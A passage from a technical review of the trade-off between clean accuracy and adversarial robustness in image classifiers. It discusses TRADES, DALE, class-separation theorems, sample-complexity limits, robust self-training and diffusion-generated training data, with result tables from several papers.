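The trade-off between accuracy and robustness also appears under AutoAttack. The clean accuracy for β = 3 is uncertain by 1.84 points, so the first drop in clean accuracy may be chance, but raising β from 6 to 9 lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points and increased robust accuracy by less than half a point. *Robust Alignment* (2026) also tests a range of weights and puts the best β for robustness at around 6 to 8, so there seems to be little robustness to gain beyond that.

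TRADES has a much smaller advantage over adversarial training than it did in 2019. With β = 6, it is 1.2 points better on clean images and 0.4 points better under AutoAttack, but slightly worse under PGD-20.

A sweep measured only with PGD can also suggest a trade-off that doesn't exist. The ExGrad method combines gradients from clean and perturbed images, and its radius setting limits how unevenly it can weight them. When Ye and colleagues raised the radius from 0.8 to 1.2, clean accuracy fell from 83.75% to 79.77% and PGD-20 accuracy rose from 56.51% to 59.23%. But AutoAttack accuracy fell from 51.25% to 49.96%, so the model probably became less robust as well as less accurate on clean images.

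### Misleading results at low β

TRADES has a related problem at the other end of the range of its penalty weight, β. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 three times for each value of β.

| β | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 62.73% | 28.80% | 4.82% |
| 3 | 58.60% | 28.49% | 22.86% |
| 6 | 55.72% | 29.40% | 24.40% |

Raising β from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy by seven points. Robust accuracy rose by only 0.6 points when measured with PGD-10, but by almost 20 points when measured with AutoAttack. The networks with β = 1 had hardly any robustness, but PGD overestimated it because of gradient masking. In such cases, the gradient-free Square Attack caused most of the further drop in robust accuracy.

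Li and colleagues trace the masking to the way TRADES searches for perturbations. Each search tries to make the network's outputs on the original and perturbed images differ widely, and the weight update then reduces that difference. These updates can make the network stable, but they can also make the loss surface so rugged that gradient steps no longer find the perturbations that change the output substantially. The penalty is then small even though the network is fragile.

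Masking was more common with low β, small batches, high learning rates and many classes. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 256 images, it affected one run in six at β = 1 and none at β = 3 or 6. The original ResNet-18 sweep used batches of 128, so some of its robust accuracies at low β could be too high. If so, raising β increased robustness by more than the table shows, and the trade-off remains.

### DALE, which limits the clean loss

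β has no natural unit, and a user has to train several networks to find out what a given value costs. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, turned the problem around. Their method, DALE, minimises the loss on perturbed images on condition that the average loss on clean images is at most ρ. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the clean loss is cross-entropy and the robust loss is a KL divergence, much as in TRADES.

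DALE trains on

robust loss + ν · (clean loss − ρ)

and adjusts the weight ν as it goes. While the clean loss is above ρ, ν rises and training concentrates on clean images. Once the clean loss is below ρ, ν falls and the robust loss matters more. DALE also adds noise to the PGD steps, so it samples from many harmful perturbations instead of looking for the single worst one.

A larger ρ allows a worse fit to clean images. An average cross-entropy of 0.1 corresponds to a typical probability of 90% for the correct label, and 1.1 to 33%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) gives results for eleven values of ρ and two networks, measured with PGD-20. Seven of them are below.

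| ρ | Clean, ResNet-18 | Robust, ResNet-18 | Clean, ResNet-50 | Robust, ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 93.0% | 1.5% | 93.8% | 16.7% |
| 0.2 | 92.4% | 11.9% | 93.7% | 16.3% |
| 0.4 | 86.4% | 44.3% | 86.2% | 38.4% |
| 0.6 | 85.6% | 49.0% | 86.1% | 52.0% |
| 0.8 | 83.8% | 50.1% | 84.3% | 50.8% |
| 1.0 | 82.2% | 51.2% | 82.1% | 50.1% |
| 1.1 | 82.1% | 51.7% | 80.4% | 49.9% |

The ResNet-18 results show the same diminishing returns as the TRADES sweep. Robust accuracy rose by 47.5 points as clean accuracy fell by 7.4, but by only 2.7 more as clean accuracy fell by another 3.5.

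Robey describes the same exchange of accuracy for robustness in both networks, but in ResNet-50 it stops at ρ = 0.6. Beyond that, clean accuracy falls by 5.7 points and robust accuracy by 2.1, so a user who chose ρ = 1.1 would lose accuracy without gaining robustness.

Robey and colleagues also ran DALE on ResNet-18 with ν fixed, which makes it close to TRADES with β = 1/ν. This sweep shows no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. As ν rose from 0.1 to 1, putting more weight on clean images, clean accuracy fell from 86.4% to 84.5% and robust accuracy from 49.5% to 45.8%. With ν = 0.2, which corresponds to β = 5, clean accuracy was 86.8% and robust accuracy 49.3%. In the original sweep, TRADES with β = 5 reached 81.72% and 50.64% with the same architecture. The large difference in clean accuracy presumably comes from the noisy search and the training schedule, although without AutoAttack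 results some of DALE's robustness may not be real.

### What a sweep can prove

The ResNet-18 sweep is good evidence that, for this network trained in this way, a heavier penalty increases robustness and reduces accuracy. But each point on the curve shows only that one combination of robustness and accuracy is possible, not whether another method could improve both.

Other methods can improve robustness without lowering accuracy. In tests by Ye and colleagues on the same network, AWP was slightly more accurate than TRADES with β = 9, and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.2 points higher. A larger network also helps. The WideResNet with β = 6 has about the same clean accuracy as the ResNet-18 with β = 2, but its robust accuracy is 8.4 points higher.

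The TRADES loss doesn't require a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. A network that was confident, correct and stable on every image would make both terms almost zero, and β would hardly matter. When β matters, the trained network has not made both terms small. This could be because no classifier can, or because the network is too small, the training set too limited or the optimisation poor.

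In one case on MNIST, the network or its training seems to be responsible for the drop in clean accuracy. The small network in the sweep fell to 99.16% clean accuracy at a budget of 0.1. Zhang and colleagues also trained a larger network for longer, with β = 6 and a budget of 0.3. Its clean accuracy was 99.48%, compared with 99.50% after ordinary training, a difference of two test images in 10,000. Its robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 96.07%.

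## Separated image classes and the case against an inherent trade-off

With TRADES, a large enough network gave up almost no clean accuracy on handwritten digits. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that the same should be possible on photographs, because images of different classes are much further apart than an attacker can move an image. They proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever classes are separated in this way, and concluded that the trade-off comes from current training methods rather than from the data.

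### How far apart the classes are

Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from every training image, and then from every test image, to the nearest training image with a different label. They used CIFAR-10, MNIST, Restricted ImageNet and SVHN, a collection of house-number digits cut from street photographs.

| Dataset | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Budget ε |
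| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The CIFAR-10 figure of 0.212 means that even in the closest pair of training images from different classes, at least one colour value differs by 54 levels. The usual attack can change each value by at most 8 levels. Perturbations could make two images identical only if the images were within 2ε of each other (0.062 on CIFAR-10), and every distance in the table is larger than 2ε.

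The figures leave out a few bad examples: Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 SVHN training images and a similarly small number from Restricted ImageNet. One SVHN photograph appears twice, labelled "1" and "5", and three pictures in Restricted ImageNet are labelled once as a cat and once as a dog.

The impossibility results rely on constructed data whose classes are not separated. The alternating intervals touch, and the weak features in the example by Tsipras and colleagues overlap between classes.

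### Why separated classes allow a perfect classifier

Yang and colleagues call data r-separated if any two points from different classes are at least 2r apart. They prove that r-separated data always have a classifier with 100% clean accuracy and 100% robust accuracy up to a budget of r. If the distance measured on CIFAR-10 held for all possible images of its classes, r would be 0.106, more than three times the attacker's budget.

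The classifier measures the distance from an image to each class, meaning to the nearest image that could belong to that class, and picks the closest class. Suppose x is a photograph of a cat, and an attacker changes it to x′, which is less than r away.

- The distance from x′ to the cats is less than r, because x is itself a cat.
- The distance from x to the nearest dog is at least 2r, and the attacker can shorten it by less than r. So x′ is more than r away from every dog.

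The classifier therefore still labels the image "cat", and the same argument rules out every other class. With the CIFAR-10 numbers, the attacked image is at most 0.031 from the nearest cat image and at least 0.181 from any image of another class.

The proof in the paper uses scores, which connect the result to the training of networks. The score of class i is

f(x)ᵢ = dist(x, class i) / r

and the lowest score wins. Moving an image changes its distance to a class by no more than the length of the move, so each score changes by at most 1/r per unit of change in the image. In other words, the local Lipschitz constant of each score is at most 1/r. An unmodified cat has a score of 0 for "cat" and at least 2 for every other class. A perturbation of size r can raise the first score to at most 1 and lower the others to no less than 1, so it can produce a tie but can't reverse the order.

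The argument needs both a gentle slope and a wide gap between the scores. A constant classifier has zero slope, but it has no useful gap because its scores don't depend on the image.

The classifier in the proof is also defined using every image that could be a cat, not just the 5,000 cats in the training set. If it measured distances only to the training images, it would be an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier, and the theorem doesn't establish how accurate that would be on new images.

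To show that a neural network can represent such a classifier, Yang and colleagues trained standard networks with access to the test images. On CIFAR-10, the trained network reached 100% clean accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy on those images, and the figures for SVHN and MNIST were similar. The networks are evidently flexible enough to fit the test set robustly, but this doesn't show that they would do as well on images they weren't trained on.

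### What existing methods achieve

Yang and colleagues considered two explanations for why training doesn't find a perfect classifier, if one exists. Training methods might not make the network smooth enough around the images, or they might make it smooth enough only around the training images.

They compared adversarial training and TRADES with three other methods. Gradient regularisation, in Finlay and Oberman's version, adds a penalty on the squared length of the loss gradient at each image. Locally linear regularisation, by Qin and colleagues, looks for the perturbation at which the loss differs most from a linear approximation, and penalises both that difference and the change in loss that the approximation predicts. Robust self-training adds the loss on perturbed images, weighted by λ, to the loss on clean ones. It normally uses unlabelled images too, but this comparison did not include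 them.

They estimated the local Lipschitz constant by searching around each test image for the perturbation that changed the network's outputs most relative to the perturbation's size, then averaging the ratios. The table gives results for a WideResNet-40-10 on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is accuracy against the PGD-10 attack, and the last two columns show how many percentage points lower each accuracy was on test images than on training images.

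| Training method | Clean | Robust | Lipschitz constant | Clean gap | Robust gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 93.81% | 0.00% | 425.7 | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| Locally linear regularisation | 91.44% | 22.05% | 94.7 | 8.6 | 4.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.74% | 21.32% | 28.5 | 14.2 | 3.9 |
| Robust self-training, λ = 2 | 83.87% | 41.75% | 23.8 | 15.9 | 43.5 |
| Adversarial training | 83.51% | 43.51% | 26.2 | 16.3 | 49.9 |
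| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.55% | 46.63% | 22.4 | 14.2 | 47.7 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46% | 48.58% | 13.1 | 14.5 | 42.7 |

Some differences in this table are not trade-offs between accuracy and robustness. Gradient regularisation has lower clean accuracy than adversarial training and half its robust accuracy, so it is the weaker method here. Locally linear regularisation does look like a compromise, with clean accuracy 5.9 points higher than TRADES at β = 3 and robust accuracy 24.6 points lower. A stronger attack, which targets each wrong label in turn, lowered its robust accuracy to 14.58%. The same attack lowered the robust accuracy of adversarial training and TRADES by only one or two points.

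Smoother networks were mostly more robust, as the theorem would suggest, but there were exceptions. Gradient regularisation produced almost the same Lipschitz constant as adversarial training but half the robustness. In robust self-training, raising λ from 0.5 to 2 made the network less smooth but more robust, increasing the constant from 20.7 to 23.8 and robust accuracy from 39.58% to 41.75%. This is probably because, as the proof shows, a low constant does not help if the scores of different classes are close together.

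Adding the robust generalisation gap to the robust test accuracy gives the accuracy on attacked training images. This is only about 25% for gradient regularisation and 27% for locally linear regularisation, so these methods fail even on images the network has seen. Adversarial training reaches 93% on attacked training images but 44% on attacked test images.

The adversarially trained network's clean accuracy follows a similar pattern. It labelled 99.84% of the clean training images correctly, against 100% for the ordinary network, so the loss of ten points shows up almost entirely on new images. This is good evidence that robust training generalises badly, but it doesn't show why. A network that had to give up useful but fragile patterns could still memorise its training images, and would then show the same gap.

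On MNIST, the trade-off depends more clearly on the network. Yang and colleagues trained two networks with TRADES and raised β from 1 to 6. In the smaller network, clean accuracy fell from 99.26% to 97.54% and robust accuracy from 96.60% to 93.68%. In the larger one, clean accuracy stayed at about 99.6% and robust accuracy rose from 98.10% to 98.73%. The larger network reached 99.51% clean accuracy with ordinary training, so training it for robustness did not lower its clean accuracy.

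On Restricted ImageNet, where the perturbation budget is much smaller, TRADES with β = 3 had 82.28% robust accuracy and 90.75% clean accuracy, 2.7 points below the clean accuracy of ordinary training.

### Adding dropout

If the trade-off comes from poor generalisation, a technique that improves generalisation should reduce it. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step so that the network can't depend too much on any of them. They switched off 20% of units on CIFAR-10 and 50% on SVHN, and again measured robust accuracy with PGD-10.

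| Dataset and method | Clean, without | Clean, with dropout | Robust, without | Robust, with dropout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 93.81% | 93.87% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 83.51% | 85.20% | 43.51% | 43.07% |
| CIFAR-10, robust self-training, λ = 2 | 83.87% | 85.49% | 41.75% | 40.24% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, β = 3 | 85.55% | 86.43% | 46.63% | 49.01% |
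| CIFAR-10, TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46% | 84.69% | 48.58% | 52.32% |
| SVHN, ordinary | 95.85% | 96.66% | 2.66% | 1.52% |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 91.68% | 93.05% | 54.17% | 57.90% |
| SVHN, robust self-training, λ = 2 | 92.39% | 95.19% | 51.39% | 55.22% |
| SVHN, TRADES, β = 3 | 91.85% | 94.10% | 54.37% | 62.41% |
| SVHN, TRADES, β = 6 | 91.83% | 93.46% | 58.12% | 63.24% |

On SVHN, dropout improved accuracy both on clean images and under attack for every robust method. TRADES with β = 3 gained 2.3 points on clean images and 8.0 under attack, so at least part of its earlier loss of clean accuracy was avoidable. Its clean accuracy was still 2.6 points below that of the ordinary network with dropout.

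The CIFAR-10 results are much less favourable. TRADES improved both clean and robust accuracy, but at β = 3 its clean accuracy rose by only 0.9 points and remained more than 7 points below that of ordinary training. For adversarial training and robust self-training, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell, which is again a trade-off. Yang and colleagues ran each experiment once, so the fall of 0.44 points for adversarial training could be due to chance.

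Dropout also made the robust methods smoother on SVHN. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the Lipschitz constant only for TRADES and the ordinary network, although they write that it made all the methods smoother. The constant rose from 26.2 to 31.6 for adversarial training and from 23.8 to 34.5 for robust self-training.

A generalisation gap can narrow because accuracy falls on the training images, so a narrower gap isn't necessarily an improvement. For TRADES with β = 3 on SVHN, the robust gap shrank from 33.3 points to 7.9. Robust accuracy rose by 8.0 points on test images but fell by 17.4 points on training images, from 87.7% to 70.3%. For adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the gap shrank entirely because accuracy on training images fell.

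The SVHN network with dropout also has a clean gap of only 0.5 points. Its error rate is almost as high on the training images as on the test images, so its remaining loss of clean accuracy is not a failure to generalise in this sense. Dropout might be limiting the network's accuracy, or the network might be too small or too briefly trained.

Some of dropout's benefit may come from limiting the damage of training for too long. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through adversarial training and then declines, even as the network keeps improving on training images. On CIFAR-10 under PGD-10, robust accuracy fell from 56.8% at its peak to 48.6% at the end of training. Their TRADES network fell from 55.9% to 49.4%.

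Yang and colleagues trained for a fixed 120 passes through the CIFAR-10 data and mention no early stopping. Their TRADES network with β = 6 scored 48.58% without dropout, close to the 49.4% that Rice and colleagues measured at the end of training. Dropout raised the score to 52.32%, still well below the result Rice and colleagues got by stopping early. The comparison is rough because the training schedules differed and Rice and colleagues used the test set to choose when to stop. Rice and colleagues also tried several other remedies for overfitting, but not dropout. Of those they tried, only training on extra unlabelled images clearly beat early stopping.

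The benefit of dropout can also depend on where it is placed in the network. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) describes networks trained on MNIST with a single-step attack. In earlier work, dropout in its usual position near the output had not significantly improved robustness, but in these networks, adding it after every nonlinear layer did. Too much dropout lowered accuracy on both clean and attacked images.

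### Separation in a sample

The theorem applies to every image that could belong to a class, but the measurements cover only images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore don't imply perfect accuracy and robustness on new images. But they argue that images from different classes must rarely be very close together, since no such images appear in the test sets, and that high accuracy on those test sets should still be possible.

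One of their checks makes the measured distances look less informative. They gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels and measured the distances again. The smallest distance was 0.125 between training images and 0.098 from test to training images, both above 2ε. Yet no classifier could classify more than about 10% of new images correctly if their labels were random. A sample can therefore pass the separation test even when its labels are unrelated to its images.

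Yang and colleagues compared real labels with random ones to show that real classes are further apart. The smallest distance between images with different labels is larger with the real labels, but the average distance from an image to the nearest training image with a different label is almost the same, at 0.479 with real labels and 0.476 with random ones. The ℓ∞ distance between two photographs is the largest difference between any of their 3,072 corresponding colour values, so almost any two photographs are far apart, whatever they show.

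Human performance gives a better reason to believe that image classes are separated. Prach and Lampert (2024) point out in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that people are usually accurate on these tasks and that small perturbations don't affect them. If a person can label nearly all images correctly before and after any allowed perturbation, then that person is a robust and accurate classifier, so such a classifier exists.

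Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue instead that image classes overlap. They show a picture that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog, and note that photographs lose information that would settle such cases. In their analysis, requiring robustness increases the overlap, because each image's label must also apply to nearby images, which blurs the border between classes. For CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 2/255, they calculate that no classifier can exceed 67.49% certified robust accuracy. The best method in 2023 had reached 62.84%.

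This ceiling is probably too low. To calculate it, Zhang and Sun used the training set to estimate the probability of every possible image. Their method, kernel density estimation, replaces each training image with a small cloud of probability, and clouds around images of different classes can overlap even if the classes don't. The ceiling is also meant to hold for any classifier, however it is trained, but the strongest CIFAR-10 model without MeanSparse has a robust accuracy of 73.71% against the best attack on record, at the much larger budget of 8/255. That figure is an upper bound because attacks can miss adversarial examples, so it doesn't strictly refute the ceiling, but attacks would have to miss a great many for the ceiling to be right.

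Morris and colleagues' theorem on decision boundaries doesn't help us generalize from a sample to all possible images. Its version for finite training sets assumes that every point in the region could have either label, which is the opposite of separation.

### The No Free Robustness theorem

Suppose that the classes really are separated. A perfect classifier then exists, but a learning algorithm has to find it from a limited number of examples. Prach and Lampert proved that this can be impossible. Their "No Free Robustness" theorem says that for any number of training examples n, there is a family of two-label problems with these properties:

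- Every problem in the family has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy.
- A simple learning algorithm finds a classifier with 100% clean accuracy on every problem.
- Every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51% across the family.

Each input has d = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 numbers. The first d − 1 are large features, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, so together they form a corner of a hypercube. A fixed rule φ gives each corner a label, +1 or −1. The last number is the label multiplied by a tiny amount δ. The family contains one problem for every possible rule φ, including rules with no pattern.

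For a training set the size of CIFAR-10's, n is 50,000 and d is 23. The 22 large features define about 4.2 million corners. Two inputs with different labels must be at different corners, so they differ by 2 in at least one feature, and the classes are separated with r = 1. If δ is 0.01, an attacker with a budget of 0.01 can move an input only 1/200 of the distance between classes.

The sign of the last number is the label, so a classifier that uses it has perfect clean accuracy. But the attacker can set that number to zero, which leaves only the corner. A classifier with φ built in can still look up the corner's label, so the attack doesn't affect it. A learner has labels only for the corners in its training set, at most 1.2% of the total. Its examples contain no information about the label of any other corner, because across the whole family φ is as likely to assign +1 as −1. It can do no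 better than chance on those corners, so its average robust accuracy is at most 50.6%.

The construction brings back a trade-off for the learner, though not for someone who knows φ. Suppose the attacker's budget is 2δ, enough to turn +δ into −δ. If a classifier follows the last number at a corner outside the training set, it is always right on clean inputs and always wrong under attack. If it gives one answer for the whole corner, it is right half the time, with or without an attack. Its average clean accuracy and average robust accuracy on these corners therefore add up to at most 100%, so each point of robust accuracy lowers the highest possible clean accuracy by a point.

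Separation alone therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn a robust classifier. But the theorem's negative result depends on averaging over every possible rule. Under most of those rules, neighbouring corners have unrelated labels, so seeing one corner reveals nothing about the next. Photographs have more structure, since one cat resembles another in ways that a network can learn. If φ followed a simple pattern, such as the majority sign of the large features, a learner could learn it from far fewer examples and be both accurate and robust.

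Prach and Lampert also proved that if a classifier exists that is robust to ℓ∞ changes of size δ, where δ now stands for that margin, then 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉ᵈ examples are enough for a nearest-neighbour classifier to reach 99% robust accuracy against changes half that size. Here d is the number of values in an image. For CIFAR-10, with a margin of 0.106 and 3,072 values per image, the formula gives a number with 3,074 digits. They also estimated from distances between CIFAR-10 images that the images vary in only about 28 independent ways, but even then a nearest-neighbour classifier would need at least 10³¹ images to work well. Better algorithms may need far fewer, but the existence of the perfect classifier in the separation theorem does not show what training can achieve.

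### Milder limits on learning

Robust learning is still harder than ordinary learning under less extreme assumptions. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) had already proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robustness can require many more examples regardless of the algorithm, though the classes they studied overlap.

*Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) studies classes that a flat boundary can separate. If the classes are only just far enough apart to withstand the perturbations the attacker is allowed, any algorithm will, on some such data, have a robust error at least proportional to d/n, where d is the number of features and n the number of examples, while clean error can fall in proportion to 1/n. If the classes are further apart than that, robust error can also fall in proportion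 to 1/n, regardless of d. Measured distances suggest that CIFAR-10 classes are further apart than the minimum, but the result applies to linear classifiers, and deep networks are far from linear.

Network size may be another obstacle. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) replied to Yang and colleagues that a network of practical size may be unable to compute the distance-based classifier. Their proof uses a grid of points with arbitrary labels and a tiny feature that reveals the label, much like the hypercube. A linear classifier labels the clean data perfectly, but on the hardest such data, the number of weights a network needs to be robust on new points is exponential in d, whereas robustly fitting n training points takes only about n times d weights. Li and colleagues therefore conjectured that training algorithms don't cause the low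 robust accuracy of real networks.

Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, suggest that a network of moderate size might instead learn to give each training image's label to every input within that image's budget, and behave like an ordinary fragile classifier everywhere else. Such a network would be robust on the training images, accurate on new clean images and fragile on new attacked ones. This fits the 93% and 44% robust accuracies of adversarial training quite well. It doesn't explain the loss of clean accuracy, because the network would be as accurate on new clean images as the ordinary classifier inside it.

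These lower bounds also come from worst-case data. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) keeps the separation assumption and further assumes that the correct labelling varies smoothly and is confident everywhere. Under those conditions, much smaller networks are enough.

### Whether photographs resemble the hypercube

Prach and Lampert's construction combines tiny features that reveal the label with large ones that are hard to learn from, and they looked for both kinds in CIFAR-10. They broke the images into 3,072 principal components, which are directions in the space of images, ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then kept only some of the components and trained an ordinary network and a robust one on the resulting data. The robust one was a 1-Lipschitz network, whose output can never change by more than its input does. This property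 let them certify its robust accuracy, here at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255.

| Components kept | Share of variation | Clean accuracy, ordinary network | Certified robust accuracy, robust network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| 1 to 512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513 to 3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1 to 16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1 to 16 and 513 to 3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |

Components 513 to 3,072 are like the tiny last feature. They contain only 2% of the variation but are enough for 85% clean accuracy, and they are useless for robust classification. The first 16 components are like the corners. Using these components alone, a robust network trained without the usual random changes to the images robustly fit 97% of the training images but did poorly on new ones.

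The resemblance is only partial. Keeping only the first 512 components, and so discarding all the smallest ones, lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by just 3 points, to 91%, and barely changed certified robust accuracy. Most of the difficulty must therefore lie within those 512 components, where the images vary a good deal, and not in features as faint as the one in the proof.

Prach and Lampert tested whether the design of 1-Lipschitz networks causes their low clean accuracy. They trained the same network with different settings of one parameter in the loss function. One setting gave 93.2% clean accuracy and no certified robustness, while another gave 76.8% clean accuracy and 61.7% certified robust accuracy. So the design can generalise well to clean images, but none of the settings they tried gave good results on both measures.

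## More data, larger models and pre-training

The No Free Robustness theorem shows that a shortage of training examples can make it impossible to find a robust classifier even when one exists. A shortage could also explain why robust networks are less accurate on clean images, in which case more data should narrow the gap. But more data usually helps ordinary networks too, and few studies compare a robust network with an ordinary one trained on the same images.

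### From few training images to many

Tsipras and colleagues varied the number of training images for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. With few images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. The benefit shrank as they added images, and on the full datasets the adversarially trained networks were less accurate than ordinary ones.

Tsipras and colleagues explain the benefit of adversarial training as a form of data augmentation: training on altered copies of images so that the network learns to ignore changes that don't matter. This helps most when images are scarce. With plenty of images, the loss of fragile patterns outweighs the benefit, and they expect this to hold even with infinite data.

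Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, found the opposite trend on CIFAR-10. The difference in clean accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as they used more labelled images, which suggests that it might vanish with enough data.

The two findings may be compatible. Raghunathan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Min and colleagues in which the loss never disappears if the attacker is strong, but with a weak attacker it first grows with the number of examples and then shrinks to nothing. MNIST with very few images could be on the rising part of such a curve and CIFAR-10 on the falling part. But Min and colleagues checked the curve only in simulations, and 50,000 images are too few to show where it ends for photographs.

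*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports experiments on networks that process an image as a grid of patches. More training examples lowered both clean and robust error, but both errors can fall while the gap to an ordinary network stays the same.

### Correct examples that raise clean error

Raghunathan and colleagues show that adding correctly labelled examples to a training set can raise clean error even when a perfectly accurate and robust predictor exists. Their proof is for regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a label.

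Suppose each input is a list of three numbers, and the target is their weighted sum, with weights (1, 0, 2). The learner sees one example, (0, 0, 1), whose target is 2. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, (0, 0, 2), which differs from the true weights only in the first.

Adding the example (1, 1, 0), with its correct target of 1, requires the first two weights to sum to 1, and the smallest choice is 0.5 and 0.5. This improves the first weight but makes the second, which was right, wrong. If the second number varies much more than the first across inputs, the overall error increases. For example, if the two numbers are uncorrelated and have mean squares of 1 and 9, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 9 × 0.25 = 2.5.

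The harm comes from the learner's bias toward small weights, which affects the solution only where the training examples don't fully determine the weights. The harm can't occur once the examples determine every weight, so a larger training set should reduce it.

Raghunathan and colleagues give another case, in which the added examples, unlike the one here, are small perturbations of the original points. The true function is a staircase, and a straight line through a few points captures its overall slope well. Adding slightly shifted copies of those points, with correct targets, forces a smooth curve to flatten at each step. The curve then bends so much that it has large errors where training points are rare.

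### Robust self-training on unlabelled images

Robust self-training, which Yang and colleagues tested without unlabelled images, normally works as follows.

1. An ordinary network learns from the labelled images.
2. It labels a large set of unlabelled images.
3. A new network trains on both sets, with a loss on the clean images and a loss on perturbed copies.

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this removes the harm in their linear setting, assuming targets without noise and unlimited unlabelled inputs. The method considers all weights that fit the labelled examples and give predictions that no allowed perturbation changes. It picks those whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary predictor's. The true weights are among the candidates, and the method measures closeness on the same kind of inputs that determine clean error, so the chosen predictor's clean error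 is never higher than the ordinary predictor's. Its robust error equals its clean error because allowed perturbations don't change its predictions.

In the three-number example, the same rule for choosing weights gives 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.5 and 0.5. The error falls to 0.1, well below the learner's error of 1 before the extra example.

For CIFAR-10, they used 500,000 unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web pictures. All the networks below are WideResNet-28-10, and the attack is PGD-20.

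| Training method | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

This experiment includes a network trained ordinarily on the same data. Adversarial training is 7.9 points less accurate than ordinary training without the unlabelled images and 4.6 points less accurate with them. For TRADES, the gap falls from 11.2 points to 6.7. The extra images raise both accuracies and close about 40% of the gap.

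Unlabelled images don't automatically improve clean accuracy. Another method used the same images only to make the network's outputs stable under attack, and its clean accuracy was 83.2%.

The effect of robust training on clean accuracy also depends on the kind of perturbation. When the attacker could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about a tenth of its size, robust training raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%.

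### Training on generated images

80 Million Tiny Images is no longer available because it contained offensive pictures. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) looked for a replacement that needs no outside images. They trained a diffusion model on the CIFAR-10 training images alone. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise in many small steps. They used an ordinary classifier to label the generated pictures, then trained a robust network on a mixture of real and generated images.

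Gowal and colleagues found that even poor generated images helped a little. They fitted a normal distribution to the pixels of each class and sampled very blurry images from it. When these made up a fifth of the training images, robust accuracy rose by 0.93 points. With images from a diffusion model, their best network reached 66.10% robust accuracy, compared with 57.14% for the previous best without outside data. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), which compared three kinds of image generator, only diffusion images prevented the late fall in robust accuracy that Rice and colleagues had described.

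Later work improved both the loss and the training images. In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) blamed part of the trade-off on the usual robust loss, which trains a model to give the same label probabilities everywhere within the budget. They proposed comparing the model's output with the true probabilities for the perturbed image instead, a kind of standard that removes the trade-off on the alternating intervals. Nobody knows those probabilities for photographs, so in practice they replaced the KL divergence in the training loss with a squared distance. Trained with a million diffusion-generated images, their WideResNet-28-10 reached 88.10% clean accuracy and 61.51% accuracy under AutoAttack.

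In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) changed little except the diffusion model. They trained the same network design with TRADES for 400 passes and varied the number of generated images. A pass covers 50,000 images, real and generated together, so each network below received about the same amount of training. The accuracies are the highest reached during training, and robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack.

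| Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.55% | 54.37% |
| 100,000 | 88.20% | 58.85% |
| 500,000 | 90.76% | 62.76% |
| 1 million | 91.13% | 63.35% |
| 50 million | 91.24% | 64.53% |

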